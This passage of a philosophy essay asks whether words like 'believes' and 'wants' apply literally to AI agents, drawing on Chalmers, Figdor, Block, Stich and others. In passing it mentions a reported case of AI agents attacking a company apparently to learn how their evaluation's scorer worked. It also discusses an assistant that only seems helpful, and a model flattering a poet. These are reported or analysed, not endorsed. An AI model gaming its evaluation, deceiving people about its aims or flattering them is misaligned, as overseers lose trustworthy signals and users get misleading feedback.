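All of this assumes that speakers associate "belief" with some condition that fixes its reference. Alex Byrne and James Pryor argue that two-dimensionalists can't simply assume this. As Chalmers presents their objection, the theory requires a speaker who uses a name to know in advance of some property that only the bearer has. Most speakers have no such knowledge. Likewise, the user of the booking agent probably wouldn't know which of the three readings in the table to choose.

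Chalmers replies that she doesn't need one. His theory requires only that she could work out what the word refers to if she had enough information about the world and reflected on it well enough, even if she had no description in mind beforehand. This ability is idealised. Even a child who couldn't identify the referent in every case is subject to norms about what it would be rational to conclude from the evidence, and the primary intension consists of these norms. The rows of the table are therefore only rough summaries of how a speaker ought to judge, and the correct pattern of judgments might not fit any of them exactly.

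This reply answers the objection about knowledge, but it leaves a difficulty for AI. The norms about what to conclude in each column might not favour one answer. In the second column, a speaker knows everything about how people and AI systems work and still has to say whether the AI believes anything. If it would be equally rational for her to say yes or no, she has the ability that Chalmers describes, but it does not yield a verdict. Since primary intensions can vary between speakers, the user and the engineer might also reach different verdicts.

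Laura Schroeter's criticism goes further. In her view, people work out what a word refers to by trying to make the best sense of how they and others have used it, and what they learn in doing so can change their standards. A speaker today might look for the nearest thing to human memory in an AI system, but after ten years of working with such systems, she might think that memory was never the important part. On Schroeter's account, she may still be talking about the same thing.

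Chalmers could respond by building the later reflection into the ideal. The standard that counts would then be the one the speaker would reach if she had all the information and reasoned without error, even if she uses a different one today. This works if she would reach the same standard whatever order she learned things in, but Wilson's example of the islanders suggests that she might not.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker make a related objection, that such judgements depend on background knowledge of the world, so a speaker can't make them by reflection alone. This seems plausible for AI, since a person's view about whether fluent speech requires belief may depend on having met only human speakers. Chalmers thinks that background knowledge may cause us to reason as we do without justifying the reasoning. He adds that a critic who disagrees can still use primary intensions if she gives up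 their link with the a priori. For "belief", that would be a small loss. If we judge that an AI agent organised in a certain way would count as a believer, the judgement needs to stay stable as people who understand the word learn more about people and machines, but we don't need to be able to make it without experience.

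## Do the words keep their ordinary meaning when they are said of an AI?

What "belief" refers to matters for the user's sentence about the train only if she uses "thinks" in the same sense as when she talks about a colleague, and she may not. People say that a car doesn't want to start without meaning that it has desires. If her sentence is like that, it could be a good thing to say even if the agent has no beliefs.

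| How she uses "thinks" | What she tells her listener | What has to be so |
|---|---|---|
| literally, for the same property as in people | the agent believes that the 9:40 is cancelled | the agent has a belief, just as a person might |
| literally, in a second sense | the agent is in a state that we call "thinking" in machines | for example, its records list the train as cancelled and it acts on them |
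| as a metaphor | the agent is in some way like a person who thinks so | there is a likeness worth pointing out |
| out of habit | nothing definite about the agent's mind | nothing in particular |

### The same word for the same property

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor defends a view she calls Literalism. As she notes in *1. The Problem*, biologists now write in peer-reviewed journals that plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. She thinks they mean this literally and are referring to the same capacities that these words refer to in people. She draws a comparison with the periodic table, which gave chemists objective criteria for what counts as a given substance. She argues that science is now doing the same for mental capacities, and that the human case will become one example among others instead of the standard.

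Figdor's best evidence comes from mathematical models. The main example in *2. The Evidence* is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed from people making simple choices, such as whether an image matches a sample. The model treats a decision as a quantity of evidence that drifts, with random jitter, until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. If the images are blurred, the drift is slower, and people have to give up either speed or accuracy. Scientists later trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two odours, and the model fitted their choices too. Scientists don't decide whether the data fit, so Figdor takes the fit as objective evidence that flies and people share a capacity. If we infer that other people have minds because they behave as we do, Figdor thinks we should accept the parallel inference about flies.

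Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies that equations for the flow of liquids also fit motorway traffic, and nobody concludes that traffic is liquid. We also didn't learn that people make decisions from the drift-diffusion model, since psychologists assumed it when they built the model. Other models describe decisions in more detail, with a person retrieving options from memory and choosing a rule for comparing them, and no one has successfully applied these to flies. Drayson also denies that the scientific claim gives the right support to the claim about meaning. This seems correct, since a biologist could use "decide" loosely of a creature that does decide.

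The objection about flies doesn't automatically apply to AI. Drayson points out that the more detailed models describe computational states, which could occur in something other than a brain. An AI agent that looks up the available trains, compares them and applies a rule might fit such a model better than a fly does. Figdor has argued only about living things, but in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* she calls this restriction empirical and says that advances in AI may end it.

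Literalism is a claim about what speakers mean, so it could be true even if everything they say about non-humans is false. It is also compatible with any account of what belief is, as long as the same account applies to everyone. So the user could be speaking literally and still be wrong about the agent, if "belief" refers to a state found only in human brains.

### A second sense

When engineers ask how much memory a computer has, they use "memory" in a technical sense that doesn't imply the computer remembers experiences as a person does. "Thinks" might be acquiring a technical sense for AI agents too. This would explain how a careful engineer can routinely say that her agent thinks and still deny that it has a mind. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" would also let her describe the agent without claiming it has a mind, but it does so by introducing a new word rather than giving an old one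 a new sense.

Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, considers the Technical View the strongest rival to Literalism. On one version, mental words refer only to behaviour when we apply them to non-humans. On another, they refer to weaker capacities related to the human ones. Figdor objects that neither version offers a principled way to draw the line. Mantis shrimps see very differently from us, but we don't conclude that they only see in a lesser sense. Anyone who says that a fly's decision is a lesser thing because it lacks features of ours needs to show that those features are essential to deciding and not just typical of people. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, objects that Figdor's own defence of Literalism begs the question.

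Linguists can test whether a word has two senses by applying it to two things at once. "The suitcase and the room were both light" sounds like a pun because "light" would have to mean two different things. "The traveller and the AI agent both think the 9:40 train is cancelled" doesn't sound like one. This suggests that ordinary speakers have no separate machine sense of "think", though the test often misses closely related senses. It would also miss the kind of ambiguity that Nichols proposed for "free will", in which how a word refers depends on the conversation.

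### Metaphor

Smortchkova observes in her review, *Pieces of Mind*, that most readers who come across "conscious" roots or "confident" neurons in a scientific journal will resist taking the words literally, because plants and neurons seem too simple for such descriptions. The natural alternative is to read the words as metaphors. In the case of AI, this reading is attractive because it explains why people talk freely about what a program wants but, if challenged, say that it doesn't really want anything.

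But people can withdraw a claim for other reasons, such as embarrassment or doubt. Figdor adds that calling a use metaphorical assumes that the word's literal meaning excludes the case, which is the point in dispute. The description also explains more about the booking agent than about the car. A speaker could replace "It doesn't want to start" with "it isn't starting" and lose nothing. "It thinks the 9:40 is cancelled" has no equally simple replacement, because it helps a listener predict a whole range of behaviour. A metaphor can be this useful, but someone who offers this reading has to say what the likeness is, and the fuller her answer, the closer it comes to a description of belief.

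The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett hold that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides, because the rules for mental words allow us to apply them only to a human being or to something that behaves like one. Under this rule, we can't say that a chip believes something, but we might be able to say it of a machine that behaved enough like a living person.

### When scientists say that a model is confident

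Specialists use mental words in formal reports too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed primarily "motivated" by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. A more systematic example is that researchers often report how confident a language model is that a claim is true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean by this. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence.

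Researchers might ask the model how likely it is, as a percentage, that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They might ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it answers "David Fincher". Or they might ask whether the claim that Fincher directed it is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to the word "True".

Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean their talk of confidence literally. The researchers offer measurements as evidence of a model's confidence, which suggests that they think there is a fact to measure. They can't just mean the probabilities of next words, because they describe models as confident about films and not only about which word comes next. Nor can they mean any useful number that one can get out of a model, because then they would be satisfied once the numbers were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of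 the claims a model rates at 80% are true. But some of them say they want honest models, and they warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model might have some confidence of its own to report.

This is good evidence about researchers whose stated aim is honesty, but weaker evidence about engineers who only want a warning when an answer is unreliable. Keeling and Street accept that some uses may not be literal. They also think that researchers have in mind the same kind of state that people have, rather than "schmedences", states that merely resemble credences in certain respects.

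None of this makes the reports true. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. If models have none, every report of a model's confidence fails, however sincerely a scientist meant it. And if models do have them, the measurements might still miss them. Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives answer $k$ the score $x_k$, the probability of that answer at temperature $T$ is

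$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose a model chooses between "True" and "False" and gives "True" a probability of 75% at temperature 1. With the same scores, that probability is 90% at temperature 0.5 and about 63% at temperature 2. The user can change the temperature without changing anything the model has learned, so these figures can't all be the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but add that we would still need a reason to think the frequency of an answer reveals a credence at all.

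### Ascribing a belief without believing in it

Researchers who study how people interact with robots often say that someone can attribute mental states to a robot without taking any view on whether those states are real. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, for example, distinguish which mental states people ascribe to robots from whether people think robots have minds. This would make the habitual reading easy to accept, because a user could say "it thinks" and "it wants" for years without committing herself to any view about whether it really does.

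One reply is that this confuses what a person says with what she believes. A statement that ascribes a belief to an AI can be non-literal, but a person can also ascribe a belief without saying anything. Suppose the user glances at her phone, silently takes the agent to think that the 9:40 is cancelled, and expects it to suggest another train. Her ascription is most plausibly a belief about the agent. To believe that the agent thinks something is already to believe that it has that thought, and it is hard to see how she could believe this non-literally.

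So if she isn't committed to the agent's having a thought, she must have something else in mind. She might believe only that its records contain the word "cancelled", and use "thinks" as shorthand for that. She might be pretending, in a game with a child, that the agent has thoughts. Or she might have no opinion about its mind and assume for the moment that it has beliefs, as a mathematician can assume a premise she doesn't believe to see what follows.

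A defender of uncommitted ascription could answer that this last case is what she had in mind, and the dispute would then be partly about the word "ascribe". The reply to her view still has some force, because she must still say what the speaker does believe or assume. It also requires less commitment than one might fear, since the user can believe that the agent thinks something without having any theory of belief.

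### Similar to what I would say

All four readings treat the ordinary meaning of "believes" as something fixed that a speaker either keeps or departs from. Stephen Stich's theory makes it more flexible. According to Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a person who says "S believes that p" utters "p" as though she were asserting it, and says that S is in a state similar to the one that would typically lead her to assert "p" sincerely. The user's sentence would then mean roughly "The agent is in a state like the one that would lead me to say 'the 9:40 is cancelled'." It also implies that the agent's states are organised broadly as ours are, with perception, inference, desire and action connected in the usual way.

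Stich says that two belief states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what the words that would express them refer to. The context determines how much each similarity counts. His example is Mrs. T, who still says that President McKinley was assassinated but is gradually losing her memory of everything connected with it. At some stage we no longer want to say that she believes it, yet there is no exact moment when the belief stops. Suppose someone she loves then appears to be receiving electric shocks. She is told that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and it seems natural again to say that she believes he was assassinated. Nothing about her has changed, but now we care about what the state makes her do rather than what else she remembers.

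This flexibility causes little trouble among similar people, because their beliefs tend to be alike in every respect at once. It causes more trouble with a dog. When Fido barks at the foot of an oak, we say he believes the squirrel is up the tree, but we hesitate when asked whether he knows that squirrels are animals, or whether he would care if this one were a machine that smelled right. Stich thinks there is no comfortable answer under our everyday concept of belief, because it developed for dealing with one another and we seldom needed it for minds very different from ours.

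An AI agent differs from us in a different way than Fido does. The dog sees, chases and gets hungry much as we do, but has few of the beliefs that surround ours about squirrels. The agent can produce many true sentences about trains, timetables and stranded passengers, but it has never stood on a platform, and its sentences may not be connected to perception and action as ours are. "It thinks the 9:40 is cancelled" seems fine when the user is asking why the agent booked the 9:10, but too strong when she is wondering whether it understands what it would be like to miss her sister's wedding. If nothing in the conversation favours one kind of similarity over another, there may be no fact about whether she has spoken truly. Stich noticed this kind of shift with computers. He thought John Haugeland had concentrated on guilt, embarrassment and threats to self-image, where computers differ from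 us most, and so had tempted readers to deny that computers believe or understand anything.

If Stich is right, the user can say that the agent believes something without using "believes" metaphorically or in a second sense. The word has a single meaning, but the standard for applying it varies, as the standard for "tall" varies between jockeys and basketball players. The engineer who denies that the agent believes anything might then be applying a stricter standard than the user, without contradicting her. This also weakens the comparison with "water", because similarity to the speaker's own state comes in degrees and doesn't have to depend on a single hidden property. Stich would still deny that the agent has beliefs, on any standard, if its states turned out not to be organised even roughly as ours are.

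### What people say about robots and chatbots

What ordinary speakers mean when they ascribe mental states to AI is partly an empirical question. In *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI*, Noh (2023) sets aside whether these ascriptions are justified and uses experiments to test three non-literal answers: that people intend a technical sense, follow ingrained social habits, or express their own empathy.

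Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024) and found that 67% attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more often attributed more. These results concern feelings and sensations, not belief. In 2022, Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer reported that participants were much less willing to ascribe artistic beliefs and intentions to AI robots than other mental states. In a 2021 experiment by Kneer and Michael Stuart, participants' use of "know" varied with what they thought a robot was capable of, which is hard to explain if they were using the word merely out of habit.

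Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people pictures of the humanoid robot iCub and asked them to move a slider towards the better of two descriptions, one mechanical ("iCub classifies cubes by color") and one mental ("iCub would like to keep this cube"). Nearly half of the participants favoured the mental descriptions, although the answers overall leaned slightly towards the mechanical ones. Xijing Wang and Eva Krumhuber (2018) found that participants attributed more emotion to robots described as company for lonely people than to robots described as shop workers. Bryce Huebner (2010) found that people ascribed beliefs to robots more readily than pain or happiness.

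Noh concludes that people use words such as "believe", "know" and "decide" literally of AI, because none of the non-literal readings explains the results. He thinks emotion words are different, and that someone who says a robot is sad is expressing her own feelings for it. It isn't clear which group "desire" belongs to. Huebner's participants, like Kneer and Stuart's, ascribed desires less often than beliefs or knowledge, so when people say what an agent thinks and wants in the same sentence, they might mean "thinks" literally and "wants" less literally.

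Noh's argument works by elimination, so it depends on his list of alternatives being complete. Murray Shanahan suggests that a chatbot plays a character, and people might be describing that character, which is a reading Noh doesn't list. Questionnaire percentages are also limited evidence of what people mean. In Noh's example, someone agrees that a robot feels pain if it is damaged, but means only that its program will make it act as if it did. The slider in the iCub experiment is ambiguous too. A child can sort cubes by colour and also want to keep one, so a mark in the middle might mean that both descriptions are true, that neither is, or that the participant doesn't know.

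A better experiment would test what people infer. Participants who agree that the agent thinks the 9:40 is cancelled would be asked whether it could be mistaken, whether it has a reason for thinking so, and whether it would change its mind if the train pulled in. If they are using "thinks" in its ordinary sense, they should say yes to most of these questions. Asking whether the agent "really" thinks so is less helpful, because "really" may raise the standard for thinking, much as Horgan says that mentioning determinism raises the standard for freedom. Even if everyone passed the test, it would show that people mean what they say about AI agents, not that what they say is true, since people also meant it when they said that the sun goes round the earth.

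## Where does the causal-profile reading fail for AI?

If the user means "thinks" literally, her sentence about the train is true only if the agent has a state of the right kind. On the causal-profile reading, a state is of the right kind because of its typical causes and effects. Philosophers objected to this reading long before language models existed, and some of their objections become more pressing when the supposed believer is a program that engineers can copy, pause and retrain.

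### How much detail should the profile include?

Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that no amount of detail is the right amount. He calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. Functionalists had accused those who identify mental states with brain states of chauvinism, because that theory excludes any creature without a brain like ours. Block turns the accusation against functionalism itself:

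1. If the profile is coarse, some things without minds have it.
2. If the profile is fine enough to exclude those things, some creatures with minds lack it.
3. No profile in between avoids both results.
4. So to be in a mental state is not just to have a state with a certain causal profile.

To support the first premise, Block imagines a body like yours whose hollow head contains a crowd of little men. Each of them follows a single rule, such as pressing a certain button if a certain light comes on while a card on the wall shows the letter G. Together, the rules reproduce your whole functional organisation. In a larger version, a billion people in China do the same job by radio for an hour. He doubts that either system feels anything.

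To support the second premise, he imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and contribute to our scientific journals. Psychologists then discover that Martians and humans work very differently inside. One species might rely on memory where the other relies on computation, or one might reason from a few axioms and many rules while the other uses many axioms and few rules. If we took the profile of belief from human psychology, we would have to say that the Martians had never believed their own scientific results.

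Inputs and outputs cause the same difficulty. If we describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, we exclude snakes, and if we describe them as signals in neurons, we exclude every machine. We could instead number them without saying what they are, but then we would have to ascribe a wealthy sheikh's mental states to the economy of Bolivia if he rearranged it so that its credits, debits and growth rates had the same structure as his mind.

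A language model takes in text and produces text, so the booking agent doesn't fit a causal profile that mentions seeing a platform and walking to it. If the profile mentions only "inputs" and "outputs", the agent may fit it, but so may Bolivia's economy, so we would learn very little from the agent's fitting it.

The first premise is less convincing for belief than for feeling. Block concedes that if the little men processed information as we do, we would have good reason to say that the system remembered things, for example because one of the men had stored a sentence-like object. Someone asking only about belief and desire could accept that the hollow-headed body has beliefs, however odd that sounds, and still deny that it has headaches.

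Block also describes a possible way around the third premise. Psychologists could start with an intuitive list of creatures that have minds and look for generalisations that hold of most of them, much as geneticists and linguists did. He thinks we can't yet know whether such a "universal psychology" is possible. If it is, he expects it to depend partly on which creatures we discover first and to leave the status of many others undecided. The booking agent might be one of the undecided cases. That would be a disappointing answer, but not a reason to reject causal profiles, because a word can have undecided cases and still apply clearly to others.

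### A machine that looks everything up

A different example shows that a profile of inputs and outputs alone is not enough, however detailed it is. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, points out that people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagines programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, choosing from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

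Block imagines a machine that gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. He thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible sentences at each of 30 turns, the list would have to cover $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$). This doesn't affect Block's argument, because a definition of intelligence should give the right answer about possible machines too. But even a language model with trillions of weights is far too small to contain such a list, so it must produce many of its replies in some other way. It could still rely heavily on memorised passages, and only research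 on particular models can establish how heavily.

The example counts against taking "belief" to refer to a pattern of behaviour, but not against Lewis's view, because his profiles include a state's effects on other mental states. No state in Block's machine has the causal role of a belief that the 9:40 is cancelled. Such a state would combine with a desire to arrive by noon in one conversation and with a desire to meet someone off that train in another, but each place in the machine's list leads only to the next line. To change what the machine seemed to think about the train, an engineer would have to rewrite every conversation that mentioned it.

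The machine also suggests that we can avoid being either too liberal or chauvinist by excluding certain ways of producing behaviour without requiring any particular one. The Martians would still count as intelligent, since their mechanisms differ from both ours and the list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose another exclusion. They think that a marionette, however lifelike, has no beliefs because explaining each of its movements involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. For the same reason, they deny that fictional characters have beliefs and think that corporations probably don't either.

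This condition would exclude Block's machine, because its programmers thought about each reply, but not the booking agent, whose developers never thought about this morning's trains. It might not exclude the billion people with radios, since each of them thinks only about the next signal to send and doesn't need to know what the artificial body is doing.

Suppose human beings turned out to work as Block's machine does. If "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing humans use, Block would then have to admit that the machine is intelligent. He compares this to an atheist being asked what he would say if he himself turned out to be God. The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. In two-dimensional terms, the machine is intelligent if we consider as actual a world where people work that way. But people don't seem to work that way, so this is no reason to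 call the machine intelligent.

### Which population does an AI agent belong to?

Lewis allowed the occupant of a role to differ between populations, so that a Martian could be in pain without having neurons. This creates a problem for AI:

1. An individual has a certain belief only if it is in the state that plays that belief's role in the appropriate population.
2. Nothing settles which population is appropriate for an AI agent.
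3. So nothing settles what an AI agent believes.

Suppose a travel company buys the booking agent and retrains it on old records in which many cancellation notices turned out to be mistakes. When a retrained copy reads that the 9:40 is cancelled, it enters the same internal state as the original agent would. The original would stop offering the train, but the retrained copy keeps offering it. If the appropriate population is every agent built on the original model, and most of them still stop offering trains reported as cancelled, the copy believes that the 9:40 is cancelled and is acting strangely, like Lewis's madman. If the population is only the retrained copies, the copy doesn't have that belief.

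Lewis's considerations for choosing a population don't resolve this. One is that the individual should not be an exception in its population. But the company could make the retrained copy typical of all agents by running a million more like it. On Lewis's account, this could change what the first retrained copy believed without changing anything inside it. Another is that the population should be a natural kind. Animals of the same species share a line of descent and usually breed with one another, but engineers can retrain a model in a dozen different ways in a week. They can also use the same weights to run a travel agent for one customer and a pirate in a game for another.

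We might choose the population using a separate theory of which systems have beliefs. Block considers this move when he asks which creatures a universal psychology should cover, and he points out that we might then just as well accept the separate theory.

The best reply is that the choice of population rarely matters. An ordinary copy of the booking agent reads the notice, stops offering the train and answers questions accordingly. The state the notice produces plays the same role in that copy, in the other copies and in most agents built on the same model, so any reasonable choice of population gives the same result. For unusual copies, where the choice does affect the result, we could ignore populations and look at the causes and effects of the state in the individual copy. The retrained copy would then not believe that the train is cancelled. We would have to give up mad belief, but this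 is a small loss, because mad belief was never as plausible as mad pain.

### Thousands of facts in the same weights

Looking at the individual copy helps only if it contains a state for each belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a reason to doubt that neural networks contain such states. They noted that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate. A person can lose one belief while keeping nearly all the others. She can also have two good reasons for doing something and act on only one. For example, a traveller might go to the station early only to collect a ticket, even though she also believes a friend she would like to see will be there.

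Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements and one more, "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no identifiable part of the second network stored the additional fact. Every weight helped to store many facts, and every fact depended on many weights. They argued roughly as follows:

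1. "Belief" refers to states that can come and go separately, and that can separately cause what someone does.
2. A network of this kind has no such states.
3. So a network of this kind has no beliefs.

They argued that if human memory works like these networks, then folk psychology is badly mistaken and people have no beliefs either. Language models are vastly larger than those networks, but they also store what they learn in training across shared weights.

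One reply is that a network can store facts together and still use them separately. A question about fish produces one pattern of activity and a question about dogs produces another, and each pattern can cause an answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that such patterns last only a moment, whereas a person goes on believing that fish lay eggs while she is asleep. We could answer that her standing belief is a lasting tendency to produce the pattern. The difficulty would then return in a weaker form, because the same weights would be responsible for thousands of these tendencies. But a change spread over many weights might alter one tendency without altering the rest. Experimenters can look for such changes in large models, and we can't predict what they will find from a network that stores 16 statements.

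AI agents have a further advantage because their memory files contain separate sentences. An engineer can delete "the 9:40 is cancelled" without changing the next line. If that sentence is the agent's belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest, then the agent's beliefs are separate in a way that nobody has shown human beliefs to be. But this answers only part of the objection. The sentence affects the agent's behaviour only because the model also responds as if it knew that passengers can't board a cancelled train, which isn't written in the file.

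### The same inner state with different contents

Even if an engineer finds a separate state with the right causes and effects, these may not determine what the state is about. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, argues for this by imagining exact physical replicas of people. His argument relies on what he calls the principle of psychological autonomy, that psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that a person shares with any replica. The reasoning is:

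1. The properties that explain a person's behaviour are ones that any exact replica would share.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they have different beliefs.
3. A person and a replica can have beliefs that differ in this way.
4. So having such a belief is not one of the properties that explain behaviour.

Stich gives four kinds of case in which beliefs differ in truth even though the believers are internally alike. In the first, Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made this morning would sincerely say the same about himself, but would be wrong. In the second, Stich is frozen, taken to Iceland and thawed a century or two later with his brain exactly as it was. He still believes it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby, but both beliefs are now false. The other two cases use a distant planet like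 Twin Earth. The inhabitants' word for one of their philosophers, or for the liquid in their lakes, refers to something different from ours, so the same sentence can express a true belief here and a false one there.

Engineers routinely make exact copies of programs, which nobody can do with a person. They could save the booking agent's complete state on Monday, when its memory contains "today's 9:40 is cancelled", and restart it on Tuesday, when the train is running. The restarted agent would have the same internal state and would again offer the 9:10, but its record, which was true on Monday, would now be false.

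Stich considers the reply that each replica shares an underlying belief with the original, and that only the belief's relations to the world differ. He accepts that they share something but doubts that it is a belief. What they share doesn't determine which person, place or time it concerns, so he thinks it has no truth value and represents nothing.

The centred worlds that Chalmers uses, which mark an individual and a time, offer an answer to this. The Monday and Tuesday agents could share the content "the 9:40 on the day I am running is cancelled". This content is true on some days and false on others, so it does represent something, and it explains why both agents avoid the train. Stich allows in an appendix that two candidates who each believe "I will win the next election" have the same belief in one ordinary sense. He therefore bases his second premise on the theory that a belief relates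 a person to something that is simply true or false in that person's world. Someone who holds that beliefs have centred contents can reject the premise.

The answer works less well for "water" and for names, because the shared content would have to be something like "the liquid around here that we call 'water'". A defender of causal profiles could instead include things outside the believer's head in the profile, as Lewis's platitudes already do when they mention facts in plain view. The defender would then have to give up the first premise, since replicas in different surroundings would have states with different profiles. Either way, the objection concerns what a belief is about, and a causal profile could still be what makes the state a belief rather than, say, a desire.

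### The same behaviour from opposite desires

Behaviour may not even determine what an agent wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They represented an agent's desires by a reward $R$, which gives a number to everything that might happen, and everything between its desires and its actions by a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Observers see only the policy, $p(R)$.

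Now let $\bar{p}$ be the reversed planner, which does with any reward whatever $p$ would do with the opposite reward, so that $\bar{p}(R) = p(-R)$. If we give the reversed planner the reversed reward, the two reversals cancel out:

$$\bar{p}(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

With two actions, the example looks like this:

| | reward for booking the 9:10 | reward for keeping the 9:40 | planner's rule | action |
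|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary pair | 1 | 0 | choose the higher reward | books the 9:10 |
| reversed pair | −1 | 0 | choose the lower reward | books the 9:10 |

Suppose an agent helps a traveller reach her destination. On one interpretation, it wants to get her there and acts sensibly. On another, it wants to leave her stranded and always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Watching the agent for longer won't help, because both interpretations predict the same action in every situation. Choosing the simpler one won't help much either, since the second takes only slightly longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about how desires lead to action, and that we can't get these from behaviour.

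The planner also includes the agent's beliefs, so there is a less perverse alternative in which the agent wants the traveller to be late and acts sensibly on this desire, but mistakenly believes that the 9:10 is the slower train. Block describes a similar ambiguity with pain. Someone may groan because he is in pain and has ordinary preferences, or because he is not in pain but has an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. An assistant that wants to help might give the same answers for a long time as one that only wants to seem helpful.

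Lewis's Action platitude, that people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they desire, is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. An agent that always did the opposite of what it believed would bring about what it desired would violate the platitude every time it acted, so the state with the reversed reward would not be its desire. If an engineer found that a program gave each option a number and chose the option with the lowest, she would conclude that the numbers were costs, not that they measured desires the program always acted against.

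The mistaken agent satisfies Action, but its belief conflicts with the timetable it has just read, which violates Lewis's other platitudes about how people form beliefs. These platitudes hold only for the most part, though, and people do sometimes misread timetables or act against their wishes, so some uncertainty remains. The assistant that wants only to seem helpful is harder to rule out, because it needn't violate any platitude. To identify it, we would have to find a situation in which seeming helpful and being helpful require different actions, or find out what is happening inside it. An account that mentions only the system's behaviour so far can't distinguish this assistant from one that wants to be helpful, whereas an account that mentions inner causes at least gives us something more to look for.

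### Does "because it wanted to" explain anything?

Ascribing desires to an AI might not explain its behaviour. If "desire" means whatever causes a certain kind of behaviour, then someone who says that the agent booked the 9:10 because it wanted to is saying only that whatever caused the booking caused it. A candidate for a medical degree in a play by Molière gives the same kind of empty explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep.

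Donald Davidson gave part of the answer when he pointed out that a trivial description can pick out a real cause. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative, but if a short circuit started the fire, "the cause of the fire" refers to that short circuit. So the objection shows at most that calling something a desire may be a poor way to explain what it caused, and desires could still be causes.

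How poorly a desire explains an action depends on how much its causal profile includes. If we identify a desire by one effect, as "whatever made the agent book the 9:10", it explains that booking very badly. On Lewis's account, a single desire has different effects when it combines with different beliefs. For example, an agent that wants to get the traveller there by noon should reject a cheaper train once it learns that the train arrives at one o'clock. We could not have predicted this just from knowing that something made the agent book the 9:10.

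The objection therefore applies to many casual explanations of what chatbots do. Someone might say that a model praised a bad poem because it wanted to please the poet. If she has no other evidence of this desire and wouldn't predict anything further from it, she has only described the praise again. If she predicts that the model will also agree with the poet's mistakes about grammar, and will be more critical when it thinks someone else wrote the poem, she has offered an explanation that could turn out to be false.

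### Does belief require consciousness?

A system might have the whole causal profile and still lack something that belief or desire requires. In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, Rebecca Lowe argues that words such as "reasoning", "knowing" and "deciding", in their ordinary sense, apply only to conscious beings. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Lowe thinks AI systems do only "zombie reasoning", because they produce the outputs of reasoning without any inner life. She points out that we don't say a person reasoned when their leg jumps after a doctor taps their knee, or when they steer a car without attending to the road.

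If she is right, and if the same is true of "believes" and "wants", then no causal profile is enough unless it includes conscious experience. But her examples may not show that experience is required. The jumping leg involves no experience of deliberating, but it also involves no inference or weighing of options. A commenter on Lowe's essay made this point and also argued that if consciousness is what makes something reasoning, and zombies are conceivable, then for all we know everyone else is a zombie. Yet we correctly say that other people reason, and we judge this by what they say and do.

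Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that desire doesn't depend on consciousness. They quote Timothy Schroeder, who observes that on the standard theory desires depend on structures that motivate action, so a desire remains a desire whether or not the person is conscious of it. They also think we can conceive of an agent who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it, which would be a counterexample to theories that tie desire to pleasure. They know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that including conscious experiences in belief's profile explains anything better than leaving them out.

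They also think that AI agents might be conscious. On global workspace theories, a state is conscious if the system broadcasts it to many of its parts, and the memory stream of the Smallville agents may already do something like this. But on this reply, whether the agents have beliefs depends on a theory of consciousness that many people reject. The reply that belief doesn't require consciousness seems better. Block, a critic of functionalism, gives it some support. In 1978, he thought we could conceive of how psychologists might explain believing and desiring, but not of how they might explain what experiences feel like.

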